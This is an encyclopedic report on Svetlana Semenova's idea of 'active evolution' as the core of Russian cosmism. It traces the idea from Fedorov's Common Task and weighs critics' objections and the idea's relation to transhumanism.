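# Active evolution: Svetlana Semenova's reading of Russian cosmism

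## Semenova, Fedorov and the origin of the term

Active evolution (активная эволюция) is the idea that humanity should consciously direct evolution, including that of the human body, guided by reason and moral sense. The name comes from Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), a Russian literary scholar who considered it the central idea of Russian cosmism. "Russian cosmism" is a label for a varied group of religious thinkers and scientists, working from the second half of the nineteenth century on, who gave human beings an active role in the cosmos. Most of them predate the label. Nikolai Fedorov, whom Semenova placed at the head of the group, died in 1903. Cosmism became an influential trend in philosophical discussions in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Filosofia's *Cosmism*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of Russian thought.

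Fedorov wrote about resurrection, duty to one's ancestors and the regulation of nature. "Active evolution" is Semenova's phrase for what she found in his work and in that of a dozen or so other writers. In Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana* (2021), Mikhail Epstein remarks that she followed Fedorov so faithfully that her own thought is often hard to tell from his.

### Fedorov and the Common Task

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince, P. I. Gagarin, and lack of money kept him from finishing his studies in Odessa. According to Krugosvet's *Федоров, Николай Федорович*, an entry in a Russian online encyclopedia, Fedorov taught history and geography in district schools from 1854, worked as a librarian in Moscow from 1869, and spent his last years in the archive of the foreign ministry. His works came out only after his death, edited by two disciples, Nikolai Peterson and Vladimir Kozhevnikov,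 as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. The volumes appeared in 1906 and 1913, and the print runs before the revolution were a few hundred copies. Young (2012), in *The Russian Cosmists*, recalls that Fedorov was still obscure in 1964, when a Yale seminar on Dostoevsky divided up its report topics. Young chose last, got Fedorov, and found his first information in a footnote to an edition of Dostoevsky's letters.

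The Common Task (общее дело) is Fedorov's project of uniting humanity to defeat death and resurrect everyone who has ever lived. Resurrection is its highest goal for an ethical reason. People receive their lives from their parents, and Fedorov held that they owe those lives back. To return them, people would have to master the blind forces that kill, both outside the body and inside it, which Fedorov called the regulation of nature. Anastasia Gacheva (2019), in *Русский космизм в идеях и лицах* (Russian Cosmism in Ideas and Persons), contrasts regulation with exploitation. Exploiters intervene in nature without understanding its laws or considering the consequences, while regulators study how the whole works before trying to control it. The same principle applies to the body, as in Fedorov's aphorism "Our body must be our task". In Russian, the aphorism nearly rhymes *telo* (body) with *delo*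 (task), the word used in the project's name.

Gacheva, Semenova's daughter and her co-editor on Fedorov's collected works, also points out that Fedorov presented the future as an assignment, a plan for people to think through and carry out, rather than trying to predict it.

Later writers usually sort the cosmists into two branches. The religious one includes the philosophers Vladimir Solovyov, Sergei Bulgakov, Nikolai Berdyaev and Pavel Florensky. The scientific one includes the physicist Nikolai Umov, the naturalist Nikolai Kholodny, the biologist Vasily Kuprevich and, most important for this report, Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), who developed the theory of the biosphere, the part of the Earth that living things inhabit and shape. Vernadsky thought the biosphere was passing into a further stage, the noosphere, in which human thought becomes a force shaping the planet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky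 (1857–1935), the theorist of space travel, had his own "cosmic philosophy", in which atoms wander through the universe and truly live only in the brains of higher, immortal beings.

### From Camus to Fedorov

Semenova graduated from Moscow State University in 1964 as a specialist in French language and literature. Her early philosophical interest was existentialism, above all Albert Camus and Jean-Paul Sartre. She admired how deeply they explored the tragedy of looking for meaning in a meaningless world. In 1972 she discovered Fedorov and came to believe that people could escape this tragedy.

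Filosofia reconstructs her argument roughly as follows. Existence is absurd because everyone returns to nonbeing. The existentialists see this clearly but never propose to change being itself. They look for relief in what an individual can do within the given terms, in art or in politics. An artist's works may outlast the artist, which is a symbolic victory over death, but the artist is still dead. Sartre wanted to change the world's politics and morals, but not mortality. In *Preodolenie tragedii* (Overcoming Tragedy, 1989), Semenova complained that the artistic, playful purposes Camus recommends cannot "transform the natural foundation of things". Fedorov begins from that foundation. If death makes life absurd, the task is to abolish death for everyone, including those who have already died.

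Whether this answers Camus depends on where the absurd comes from. If mortality is its only source, Fedorov answers him directly. If the trouble is that the world offers no reasons for living, an immortal person has the same trouble for longer. In her book on Fedorov, Semenova considered the worst case, in which there is no God and the world has no meaning, and wrote a reply for Fedorov: "we must impart meaning to it". Fedorov himself claimed that the Common Task was the true embodiment of Christ's teaching, and Epstein says Semenova's willingness to let the project stand without God is probably her most obvious departure from him. The departure was useful for a historian of ideas, because a task that holds whether or not God exists can include unbelieving scientists as well as priests.

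### The term in Semenova's writings

In 1977, five years after the discovery, Semenova published an essay on Fedorov in the almanac *Prometei*. Some have since read the essay as transhumanist, meaning that it supports the view that people may and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. In 1978 she wrote an encyclopedia entry that named Fedorov as the founder of cosmism. The 1982 edition of Fedorov's works was the first collection of them published in the Soviet period and the first ever printed in large numbers. Critics soon attacked it. Semenova led a seminar on Fedorov from 1987 until her death, and from 1988 she held a research post at the Gorky Institute of World Literature in Moscow.

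The best-known image of active evolution is humanity taking hold of evolution's steering wheel. Semenova used it in an essay on the scientist Vernadsky, published in 1988, five years before she used it to define the whole current in her introduction to *Russkii kosmizm* (Russian Cosmism), the 1993 anthology she edited with Gacheva. The philosopher Vadim Rozin quotes the introduction at length to argue with it in *Комментарии к вступительной статье С.Г. Семеновой «Русский космизм» (смена оптики осмысления)* (Comments on S.G. Semenova's Introductory Article "Russian Cosmism": A Change of Optics, 2023).

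Semenova defines active evolution as "the necessity of a new conscious stage in world development", when humanity "takes, so to speak, the steering wheel of evolution in its own hands" and directs the world's development as reason and moral feeling dictate. Active-evolutionary thinkers see the human being as an intermediate creature, still growing and far from perfect, but also consciously creative and called to transform both the outer world and its own nature.

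In the Russian sentence, humanity directs the development of the world, so the scope is wider than biology. "Necessity" can mean that the new stage ought to come or that it is bound to come, and Semenova did not choose between the two. A few lines later she wrote that the humanism of the cosmists rests on deep knowledge and follows from the aims and tasks of natural, cosmic evolution itself, which makes the human project a continuation of nature's own. This exasperates Rozin. The only explanation he can find in the introduction for how any of it is possible is that evolution will go that way, and he objects that present-day evolutionary theory describes nothing of the kind.

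Semenova also suggested renaming the current, because "active-evolutionary" would perhaps describe it more exactly than "cosmic" (the English version in Filosofia omits the "perhaps"). She argued that cosmic expansion is only one part of the programme, whose substance is to widen the rights of conscious and spiritual forces so that spirit governs matter. The word "cosmic" brings to mind rockets and the settlement of space, and obscures the cosmists' concern with the individual person, illness, death and the hope of immortality. That concern had drawn her to Fedorov in 1972. The anthology was still published as *Russian Cosmism*, and the older name remains in use.

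### Who belongs to cosmism, and did Fedorov found it?

This definition is too broad to identify the cosmists without a list, and writers have never quite agreed on one. In 1993 Semenova named twelve thinkers as cosmists. She treated Solovyov, Florensky, Bulgakov and Berdyaev as less central, as philosophers whose work contains a line of thought close to cosmism. Later accounts treated these four as central.

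| Thinkers | Semenova, 1993 | Young | Gacheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhovo-Kobylin (playwright) | cosmist | forerunner | forerunner |
| Tsiolkovsky | cosmist | scientific cosmist | a special place of his own |
| Vernadsky, Chizhevsky, Kuprevich | cosmists | scientific cosmists | scientific branch |
| Umov, Kholodny | cosmists | no section of their own | scientific branch |
| Gorsky, Setnitsky, Muravyov | cosmists | followers of Fedorov | religious branch |
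| Solovyov, Bulgakov, Florensky, Berdyaev | close to cosmism | religious cosmists | religious branch |

The philosopher A. P. Ogurtsov, whom Rozin cites against Semenova, thinks the term covers completely heterogeneous currents, from open faith to atheism, and from mystical insight to forecasts on quite rationalist foundations. He asks what, if anything, unites them. He sees this as a deeper problem than the shifting boundaries that are normal for any school historians define after the fact. He also rejects the belief that cosmism is uniquely Russian, since cosmic philosophies exist abroad. Semenova had called the Russian current unique. Gacheva partly concedes the point, defining Russian cosmism as one of the original variants of a worldwide cosmism.

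Semenova saw kinship between the Russian thinkers and Henri Bergson, the French philosopher of creative evolution, and the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo. The closest was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who joined Christianity to evolution and had his own concept of the noosphere. One of her last books is a study of Teilhard, which Epstein calls the most fundamental in Russian.

The claim that Fedorov founded cosmism is easier to dispute than the claim that cosmism exists. Alexandrov, a critic of this genealogy, points out that a 1970 encyclopedia entry counted Fedorov as a cosmist only "in part". Eight years later, Semenova's entry described him as the founder. Encyclopedia entries cannot settle who influenced whom, but these two show that Fedorov was not generally agreed to be the founder when she began to write.

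Alexandrov's point about Tsiolkovsky is harder to answer. Tsiolkovsky said he learned of Fedorov's ideas only after Fedorov's death, when he himself was at least forty-five. Krugosvet lists him among those whom Fedorov influenced, and both statements can be true, since *The Philosophy of the Common Task* was in print for the last decades of Tsiolkovsky's life. But he encountered Fedorov's ideas too late for them to be the origin of his thinking.

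Alexandrov objects that Vernadsky expected the noosphere to arise by natural law, as a further phase in the planet's history, whereas Fedorov's project is a duty that people may take up or refuse. If the noosphere is coming anyway, nobody needs to direct evolution, and Vernadsky seems an odd member of a school that Semenova defined by that task.

Gacheva argues that the cosmists share a tradition because they have central ideas in common. She calls Fedorov the "syncretic progenitor" of cosmism, whose philosophy contains the movement's main ideas in undeveloped form. She argues that scientists and religious thinkers alike see the world as growing towards unity. They hold that life works against decay and disorder, and that human beings are its helpers. They differ over the source of this duty. The scientists hold that nature itself delegated the duty of control to humanity, because in humanity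 nature becomes aware of itself. The Christians trace the duty to God's command to tend and keep the world. The scientists therefore call the goal the noosphere, while the Christians call it the Kingdom of Christ.

Cosmists in both branches believe the body must rise along with the soul. They do not treat matter as the prison of the spirit, and in Gacheva's account this distinguishes them from esoteric traditions in which the soul rises by shedding the body. Umov looked forward to *homo sapiens explorans*, the human being as investigator, Kuprevich to *homo immortalis*, and Solovyov to Godmanhood, humanity united with God.

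Gacheva also cites a passage from Vernadsky that bears on the objection about natural law. As science becomes planetary, he warned, scientists must feel a much greater moral responsibility for the use of their discoveries for destructive ends that contradict the idea of the noosphere. Such a warning would hardly be needed if nothing could disturb the process, so Vernadsky evidently thought that people could spoil it and that their choices counted. This brings him nearer to Semenova's definition, though perhaps not all the way, because one can believe that a process advances by itself and still ask people not to damage it.

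Similarities to Fedorov's ideas do not prove his influence. Gacheva describes Bergson and Teilhard as brothers-in-thought of the Russian cosmists, not as Fedorov's heirs. If thinkers in France could reach similar ideas independently, so could a scientist in Russia, so Vernadsky's resemblance to Fedorov is weak evidence that Fedorov influenced him. Gacheva seems partly aware of this. When she writes that two branches appear "after Fedorov", she puts the phrase in quotation marks. They are needed because Solovyov, whom she counts in the religious branch, died three years before Fedorov.

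Gacheva's English summary in e-flux describes Alexander Gorsky, Nikolai Setnitsky and Valerian Muravyov as Fedorov's followers in the 1920s and 1930s. "Founder" is the right word for his relation to them, but it is too strong for his relation to Vernadsky and Tsiolkovsky. Semenova's 1993 definition does not depend on Fedorov being the founder, because it describes a view that people may hold without having read him. A reader can accept "active-evolutionary" as a name for a group of related ideas while doubting that they have a single founder.

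## What active evolution asks humanity to do

The image of the steering wheel does not explain why humanity should take hold of it, or where to steer. In Semenova's 1993 introduction the reasons lie scattered among her accounts of individual thinkers. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Evolution tends toward mind, and toward ever greater power of spirit over matter.
2. Human beings are an intermediate stage in this process.
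3. Human beings have reason and moral feeling, which can now direct the process.
4. People cannot become lastingly better unless their bodies change as well.
5. Therefore humanity should take charge of evolution, including the evolution of its own body.

The argument draws a conclusion about what people ought to do from premises that are only about how things are, so it also needs the assumption that people ought to become better. Few readers will object to that assumption. The first and fourth premises are more doubtful.

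### Whether evolution has a direction

Nineteenth-century science gave the first premise little support. Darwin explained evolution by natural selection, without any goal. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy and argued that the universe would end in heat death, a state in which nothing more can happen. Gacheva presents cosmism as a reply to this picture. In 1876 Dostoevsky invented a character who concludes that he should kill himself because everything will come to nothing. Two years later Nikolai Peterson sent Dostoevsky a letter summarising Fedorov's ideas. Peterson wrote that nature had become conscious of its own defects in the human being and was struggling to reach a higher state through human action.

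The cosmists also saw life as a force that resists decay. Living things do maintain their own order, but doing so uses energy and gives off heat, which increases the disorder around them. Life is therefore not evidence that the universe as a whole is escaping heat death.

Rozin asks why Semenova thinks evolution is heading in the direction the cosmists describe. In his view the evidence is against this: technology develops ever faster, the noosphere is not taking shape, reason is not winning, egoism is growing, and humanity is quickly approaching a fatal line. Most of these are complaints about recent history, and Semenova could reply that humanity has not yet begun to direct evolution. Rozin also remarks that modern evolutionary theory describes something quite different. He does not develop this objection, but it is harder to answer. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring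 in a given environment. A larger brain is sometimes one of them, but many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had, and bacteria have flourished for billions of years without a mind.

One can keep the conclusion without the first premise. Besides the direction of evolution, Gacheva names an ethical ground for transforming nature: people refuse to accept a blind and mortal order. Semenova relies on this ground in her reply to the worst case, a world without meaning, where she says people must give it meaning themselves. Filosofia quotes her as continuing that if God exists, people become "active tools" of his will, and that if he does not, the idea of divine existence can still serve as an ideal. People can then set out to create such an existence and gradually extend it to the whole universe.

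If evolution has no aims, Semenova cannot keep her claim that the humanism of the cosmists follows from the aims of evolution itself. She also loses some reason to expect the project to succeed, which she would have if evolution were already moving toward immortality. If people supply the aim themselves, they must show separately that they can reach it.

### Why morality needs a different body

The fourth premise distinguishes active evolution from an ordinary call to behave better. Rozin quotes a passage in which Semenova traces to Fedorov the conviction that people will improve lastingly only when they lose the natural qualities that make them "devour, displace, kill" and die themselves. An animal has to eat other living things, and each generation takes the place of the one before. Gacheva cites Solovyov, who found the same conflict in matter itself, where two bodies cannot occupy one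 place and each moment pushes the previous one out of existence. If Solovyov is right, human quarrels are a small part of a conflict that runs through the whole physical world, and better laws or schools will not end it.

This argument is persuasive about killing for food, but much less so about cruelty and the love of power, which well-fed people also show. People have made moral progress without changing their bodies, for instance by abolishing slavery in country after country. Semenova can answer that such progress is not lasting, since people may bring slavery back. But she then needs evidence that a changed body would make it last, and nobody has observed such a body.

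The premise also causes trouble for the third one. Moral feeling is supposed to guide changes to the body, but it will remain unreliable until the body has changed. Semenova wrote that moral improvement is possible only "after and together with" physical transformation. If it comes after, the people who redesign the body will be the same ones who devour and displace. "Together with" is the safer reading, because each small change to the body would bring some moral gain and so produce better judges of the next change. Semenova probably meant this, since she expected human nature to become capable of the higher ideal gradually. But this reading makes the pace of change a moral question, and the argument does not settle what that pace should be.

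### Regulating nature and living without eating

The programme starts with the world outside the body. Fedorov wanted people to bring will and reason into nature, most obviously into climate and landscape. By 1925 his idea had led to a book by P. I. Ivanitsky on regulating the atmosphere, which Gacheva lists among the works of the period. Regulation was eventually to extend to the whole universe.

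People are to regulate their own bodies at the same time. They now depend on their surroundings and stay alive by taking life from other things. The remedy is autotrophy, the ability to live without eating other organisms.

Vernadsky had written an essay on human autotrophy. Aksenov (2023) writes in *Вернадский об автотрофности человека как признаке его эволюции* (Vernadsky on Human Autotrophy as a Sign of Human Evolution) that the essay stands apart from the rest of Vernadsky's work. A French journal published it in 1925, during Vernadsky's stay in Paris, and it appeared in Russian only fifteen years later. Vernadsky proposed that people should make food by chemical synthesis, directly from inorganic matter. The human body could stay as it is, but people would no longer depend on plants and animals for food, which would change humanity's place in the biosphere.

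Semenova expected autotrophy to come from the human body rather than from factories, and gave it a religious and moral meaning. According to Filosofia, she believed the resurrected would have perfected bodies nourished entirely by sunlight and air. She connected these bodies with St Paul's promise that Christ will transform "our lowly bodies", and thought they would share the innocence of plants. Muravyov, one of Fedorov's followers in the 1920s, had a similar idea before her. The English summary of cosmist aesthetics in e-flux quotes him on future bodies that would live by photosynthesis.

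Such a body would need something like leaves, because human skin has too little area to collect enough sunlight. A resting adult uses about 80 watts. Perhaps a square metre of skin can face the sun at one time, and in full sunlight it receives about 1,000 watts, of which crop plants typically store one or two per cent. By this rough estimate, a person with photosynthetic skin would collect 10 to 20 watts at noon and nothing at night. Vernadsky's version avoids this difficulty because a factory can collect energy over as large an area as necessary.

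Plants also harm each other more than the comparison suggests. Most do not eat their neighbours, but they do displace them by blocking their light, and displacement is one of the things Semenova expected a change of body to end.

### Organs instead of machines

Full-organness (полноорганность) is Fedorov's word for a body able to make and alter its own organs at will. Although the programme aims at immortality and other planets, Semenova reports in the 1993 introduction that Fedorov thought mechanisation could be only a temporary side branch of development. In his view, people should apply the inventiveness that now goes into "artificial attachments" to the organs themselves, so that a person could fly, or see far and deep, without equipment.

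The preference follows from the premise about morality. If lasting improvement requires a changed body, better aeroplanes will not produce it, because flying leaves people as hungry and as mortal as before. Fedorov also argued, in a passage Rozin reproduces from Semenova's text, that all the worlds of the heavens will be open to people only when they can rebuild themselves from atoms and molecules, because only then will they be able to live in any environment and take any form.

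Fedorov also connected making one's own body with freedom, writing that "only a self-created creature may be free" (quoted in e-flux). He thought this self-creation began when the ancestors of human beings stood upright against gravity, long before they built anything, and full-organness would complete it.

Rozin complains that Semenova never explains how people could live without technology. If technology is "temporary", people can keep each machine until they grow an organ that replaces it, which partly answers his complaint. But the change itself would take a great deal of technology. Muravyov wanted to use medicine, chemistry and genetics to create bodies that could move at great speed without external devices, and he called this future art "anthropourgy". His laboratories would help people reach a condition in which the body no longer needs tools. A cyborg would only partly meet this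 goal, because its added parts stay in place.

### The end of death and the return of the dead

The next aim is to lengthen life until people reach what Gacheva calls practical immortality. Fedorov thought this was not enough, because every earlier generation would stay dead while the living enjoyed a life they owed to others. The regulation of nature therefore culminates in resurrection, which Gacheva describes as a process that spans generations and eras and excludes no one.

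One way to attempt resurrection is to gather the particles of the dead. Semenova found support in Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century theologian who thought it likely that the soul stays with each particle of the body after decay. The scattered particles would then still belong together, and nobody would have to track down every atom. In Filosofia, Epstein objects that this does not fit Fedorov's project, because souls with wills of their own would hold their particles together. That would give the initiative to the dead, whereas Fedorov gave it to their descendants. Another problem is that atoms pass from the dead into soil, plants and other people, so two resurrected people might need the same ones. But one carbon atom serves as well as another, which suggests that people would need to recover the arrangement of the atoms and could take the material from anywhere.

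Semenova proposed that memory preserves information about a person without any material link, and might serve resurrection better than a search for particles. She thought photography, video and holography might be forerunners of the technology required. She also took up a theory of the Belarusian physicist Aleksei Maneev, whom she had included among the twelve cosmists. Maneev supposed that the body gives off a "bio-field" at death that preserves all information about it, and pointed out that radio waves continue to exist after they leave the transmitter. But a radio wave carries only what somebody encoded in it, and physicists can detect it. Maneev's comparison shows that a lasting bio-field is conceivable, but doesn't show that one exists.

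The other way to resurrect the dead is through heredity. In her 1977 essay, Semenova argued that people could restore an ancestor from descendants, who each carry part of that ancestor. She insisted that resurrection is more a moral effort than a technical operation. In a passage quoted in Filosofia, she imagined sons and daughters who, out of love and by deliberate effort, would "give birth to their parents from their own selves".

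Genetics lets us calculate how large these parts are. A parent has two copies of almost every stretch of the genome and passes one at random to each child. The chance that none of *n* children inherits a given copy is (1/2)ⁿ, so the expected share of a parent's genome that survives in the children is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. This is 50% for one child, 75% for two, and about 97% for five.

The share of a person's genome that descendants carry falls in later generations. If a person's two children have two children each, the four grandchildren together carry an expected 61% of that person's genome, and if the pattern continues, the eight great-grandchildren carry about 52%. It would help if each restored generation restored its own parents, but any gap in one genome would carry over into the next.

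In 2018 geneticists did something like this when they partly reconstructed the genome of a man named Hans Jonatan from the DNA of his living descendants. The arithmetic of inheritance makes such a reconstruction likely to be partial.

This method relies on descendants, so it would yield nothing for people who left no children, although their brothers and sisters might supply part of what is missing. Rozin asks, with some irony, why Fedorov wanted to resurrect only the fathers, and what the departed mothers and children had done wrong. If resurrection leaves no one behind, as Gacheva says, then by "fathers" Fedorov means everyone. But the method would still leave out anyone who died in childhood.

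Even a complete genome would not bring back the person who died. Identical twins have practically the same genome, but they are two people with different memories. Someone grown from a dead woman's full genome would be like a twin born later, with no memory of her children. The same is true of cloning, which Semenova was also willing to consider. Heredity could at best supply a body, so the memories would have to come from some other record, which Semenova hoped Maneev's bio-field would provide.

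Fedorov wanted the resurrected generations to have room to live by settling the rest of the universe. In a passage quoted in e-flux, he wrote that those who once populated the tiny Earth would return to govern "enormous celestial worlds" that now have no rational beings. The playwright Sukhovo-Kobylin divided the expansion into stages, and Semenova retold his scheme in 1993. In his scheme, humanity is now in its earthly stage. In the solar stage, it will settle the space around the sun, and people will lighten their bodies to the density of air. Later it will settle the depths of the cosmos. At the density of air, a body of ordinary size would weigh less than a hundred grams. Rozin calls ideas of this kind unbridled fantasies.

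### Whether a perfected life can still evolve

Alexandrov objects that even if all this succeeded, it would not be evolution, because Fedorov recognises only two states of the world, fallen and perfected. Some of Fedorov's own words support him. According to the summary in e-flux, Fedorov and Bulgakov saw the human task as restoring the incorruptible splendour the world had "before the Fall", and a restoration ends when the original condition returns. The objection has less force against Solovyov, Berdyaev, Setnitsky and Muravyov, who developed an idea of continuous creation, in which God's work extends through the whole development of the world and history is the eighth day of creation.

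Semenova replied on Fedorov's behalf that the perfected world would keep changing. She argued that people imagine heaven as motionless because every change they know has had victims. In nature, evolution "has always brought the diminishment and death of the individual". Plato and Christian tradition understandably held that perfection does not change. But development that harms no one is conceivable, and Filosofia reports that she called this "blissful becoming". She thought eternal stasis would be closer to death than to eternal life.

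This is a good answer to the charge that Fedorov's heaven is frozen, though it may be more Semenova's answer than Fedorov's. It defends the word "evolution" less well. In biology, populations evolve because some individuals leave more offspring than others, and death makes room for the newcomers. Immortal people who redesign their own organs would develop as a person or an art does. Semenova could accept this, since her definition isn't confined to biology. But then "evolution" refers to the history of life in the first premise and means something else in the conclusion.

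### Individual freedom under a common will

Semenova thought blissful becoming was for everyone. Filosofia reports that she expected the Last Judgement to end in universal salvation, since it would be absurd to give someone a perfect body in which to suffer for ever. People not ready for transfiguration would suffer, but only for a time. This view is generous, but it raises the question of what happens to someone who does not want to take part.

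Epstein asks how individual freedom can survive once nothing separates inner desire from the outer world. If a person's wishes can directly reshape the world that others also live in, one person's desire becomes law for the rest. He sees a related danger in the self-sufficient body, which is autotrophic and so needs nobody else for food. In the erotic theory that Semenova took from Gorsky, it needs nobody else for pleasure either, since desire spreads beyond the genitals to the whole body and finally to the universe. Epstein thinks this universal togetherness turns into a colossal solipsism, in which the individual embraces the world as part of itself. He also fears that the Soviet "enemy of the people" could return as an "enemy of the universe".

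In her 1993 introduction, Semenova answered that no part of the universe is expendable, and that even a single person or atom contributes to its unity. Not every cosmist agreed. She reports that Tsiolkovsky wanted to guarantee the happiness of atoms by destroying imperfect forms of life, on Earth and throughout the cosmos, so that no atom could end up in a creature that suffers. Her principle rules this out, which counts in its favour. But the principle comes from Semenova and Fedorov, and other active-evolutionary thinkers would not necessarily respect it.

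Her answer also leaves most of Epstein's question unanswered. He remarks that many utopian projects need everyone's participation, and a person whom the project cannot do without may find it especially hard to leave. Semenova makes this problem worse by giving a lower rank to the very freedom that liberals mean to protect. She called the freedom to rush in all directions and try every temptation a "lower freedom", and the freedom to choose the good ideal the higher one. Muravyov imagined people creating a new human being together, adjusting to one another like musicians in an orchestra, in "a single harmonious pursuit of the new human ideal", but he did not say what would happen to those who preferred to pursue something else.

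The dead have even less say, because nobody can ask them whether they wish to return. If Gregory of Nyssa is right, their souls have wills and might choose not to return. Fedorov left the decision to their descendants and treated resurrection as a duty.

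## Active evolution, transhumanism and the singularity

Semenova's image of the steering wheel has an older counterpart in *Transhumanism*, an essay that the British biologist Julian Huxley published in 1957 (reprinted in 2015). Huxley compared humanity to a person suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked or trained, and unable to refuse the job.

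The essay opens with the idea that the universe is becoming conscious of itself in human beings. Fedorov had written much the same before 1903. In *The Futurology of Cosmism in the Light of Science Fiction*, Gacheva (2024) quotes him as writing that nature in the human being "begins not only to be conscious of itself but also to govern itself".

Huxley gives a better reason for taking charge of evolution than Semenova's ambiguous "necessity". In his view, people already determine its direction on Earth, whether they know it or not, for example by clearing a forest or breeding a new kind of wheat. They can choose only whether to do it deliberately. Huxley also writes of destiny, but this argument would hold even if evolution had no aim. It supports a smaller conclusion than Semenova's, though. It gives people a reason to take care over what they already affect, but no reason to think they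 can abolish death.

Huxley mainly calls for education and social reform. He wants people to explore human nature as earlier generations explored the continents, to stop building ugly towns, and to teach the techniques of spiritual experience much as others teach tennis. His formula for transhumanism is "man remaining man, but transcending himself". This is slightly at odds with his forecast that the new existence will differ from ours as ours does from that of Peking man, who belonged to another species. The essay involves no machines and no resurrection of the dead. Huxley says that most people so far have lived in misery. He names duties to oneself, to the community and to future generations, but not the duty Fedorov would have asked about, to the miserable people who had already died.

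There is no good evidence that Semenova took anything from this essay. *Filosofia* names Bergson, Teilhard and Aurobindo as the foreign thinkers who fascinated her, but doesn't mention Huxley. She probably knew his description of the human being as evolution become conscious of itself, because Teilhard borrowed it in *The Phenomenon of Man*. But she didn't need Huxley for that idea, since Peterson had already expressed it in his letter to Dostoevsky.

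### Was the 1977 essay a transhumanist manifesto?

Alexandrov calls Semenova's 1977 essay on Fedorov, in effect, Russia's first transhumanist manifesto, written before transhumanism arose. Whether it came first depends on what counts as transhumanism. Yudin, in *What Is There, After the Human Being?*, dates transhumanism's first appearance to Huxley's essay, which came twenty years before Semenova's. Krasnikov (2022) argues in *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism as the Theoretical Basis of the Modern Transhumanist Movement* that the word got its modern meaning only from an essay by the philosopher Max More in 1990, thirteen years after hers.

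The description "Russia's first" is also doubtful. In the early 1920s the Biocosmists, a group of poets and anarchists whom Young counts among Fedorov's followers, declared immortality and free movement through space to be basic human rights. If a transhumanist manifesto is a public call to defeat death by science, the Biocosmists issued one half a century before Semenova did.

Alexandrov's case is stronger on content. The 1977 essay has a passage on artificial elements in the future human body, and it draws on the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky. In his popular book *Universe, Life, Mind* (1962), Shklovsky discussed artificial intelligent beings as possible successors to natural ones. A reader who knew only this passage could reasonably take Semenova for a transhumanist.

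By 1993 she was presenting Fedorov's preference for improved organs over machines. She may have changed her mind, or she may have seen artificial parts as a temporary stage, as Fedorov saw machines. Censorship may also have played a part, because an author trying to publish an essay about resurrection in the Soviet Union had good reason to bring in an astrophysicist. The temporary-stage reading seems the most likely, since it doesn't assume she changed her mind and she was so faithful to Fedorov on other points. The same essay also has sons and daughters restoring their parents out of love. Neither Huxley nor More gave people any such duty, so "manifesto" fits one passage better than the whole essay.

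### Similar ideas and missing citations

Krasnikov finds it puzzling that the best-known transhumanist works and the programmes on the movement's websites do not name Russian cosmism as a predecessor, since cosmists and transhumanists want many of the same things. He compares the two using a method from the political theorist Michael Freeden, who sorts the concepts of an ideology by how indispensable they are. Liberty, for example, belongs to the core of liberalism, while democracy and property help to tell one kind of liberal from another.

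Krasnikov finds four ideas at the core of cosmism: that evolution is unfinished, that people can direct it, that they should become immortal, and that an ideal world lies ahead. The core of transhumanism is controlled evolution, radical life extension, humanism and "extropy", a belief in continual technical and social progress. The cosmists had to argue that human evolution could continue at all, while transhumanists assume it can and discuss the consequences, usually starting from existing technologies such as prostheses and genetic engineering. Transhumanists also tend to seek much longer lives first and treat immortality as a distant ambition, whereas most cosmists demanded immortality at once.

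Krasnikov thinks the deepest difference is that cosmists envisioned a fixed utopia, while transhumanists expect society to keep changing. This is true of some cosmists but fits Semenova poorly, since she thought eternal stasis would be close to death. Gacheva likewise describes the unity that cosmists hoped for as dynamic and full of creative forces. Krasnikov also says that transhumanists pay more attention to the ethics of controlled evolution, because cosmists consider active evolution good in itself. But Semenova included moral feeling in her definition of active evolution. Krasnikov's argument about institutions is stronger. No cosmist organisation existed that could have condemned Tsiolkovsky's wish to destroy imperfect forms of life, whereas transhumanist organisations publicly distance themselves from eugenics.

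Krasnikov's comparison shows how far the ideas overlap, but it doesn't show where transhumanists got them. He notes that their hopes of immortality have other sources, from the epic of Gilgamesh to science fiction. Other writers are less careful. In its introduction to an interview with the artist Anton Vidokle, Artnet News presents Silicon Valley's interest in "body hacking" as indebted to Russian cosmism. Genovese, in *Enchanted Biopolitics*, writes of a "unique brand of American cosmism" there, which may be a fair description but doesn't establish that anyone in California had read Fedorov.

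Russian critics of transhumanism disagree about whether Fedorov's ideas are transhumanist. Shilovskaya (2013), in *From a Society of Humanism to a Society of Transhumanism?*, finds transhumanist content in his vision of the future, while Ableev and Kuzminskaya (2026), in *Technotronic Human*, present the cosmists as an alternative to transhumanism, which they consider a dead end.

### Partial victories over death

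The cosmists could have used their distinction between whole and "fractional" ideals against transhumanism, though they developed it for other opponents. Nikolai Setnitsky drew this distinction in *On the Final Ideal*, published in Harbin in 1932. A whole ideal completely transforms the world, the human being and history, and saves everyone. A fractional ideal keeps some features of the whole one but falls short in its goal or means. As Gacheva explains, people tend to find fractional ideals practical and the whole ideal insane, but Setnitsky thought it was the fractional ideals that fail.

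Muravyov put this idea into a play, *Sophia and Kitovras*. Its heroine, an earthly form of divine wisdom, travels through a series of kingdoms, each built on someone's idea of the perfect society, and ends up in a desert among their ruins. One builder relies on the strong individual, another on the Western European model of development, and another on revolution.

Longer life for those now living is a fractional ideal by Setnitsky's test, because it does not bring back the dead. But fractional ideals have done more good than he allowed. Eradicating smallpox was a limited goal, and it saved millions of lives without transforming the universe. A transhumanist could make the same case for twenty extra years of healthy life. Setnitsky's best reply would be that people who settle for twenty years may stop pursuing the whole ideal.

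### Russian transhumanists and the 2045 Initiative

In Russia the connection rests partly on how transhumanists describe themselves. Members of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, which began in 2003, have claimed Fedorov as a forerunner. Some of them also started KrioRus, a company that stores the frozen bodies or heads of the dead in the hope that doctors will one day revive them. Nobody has yet revived a frozen human being. Cryonics shares Fedorov's refusal to give up on the dead, but it can help only people frozen soon enough after death, not those who died before the practice began.

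The entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a timetable for four artificial bodies, or "avatars". By about 2020, people would control the first remotely by thought. By 2025, surgeons would transplant a living brain into the second. The third would have an artificial brain to receive a person's mind by 2035, and the last would be a hologram-like body by 2045. The 2025 date has passed without such a transplant.

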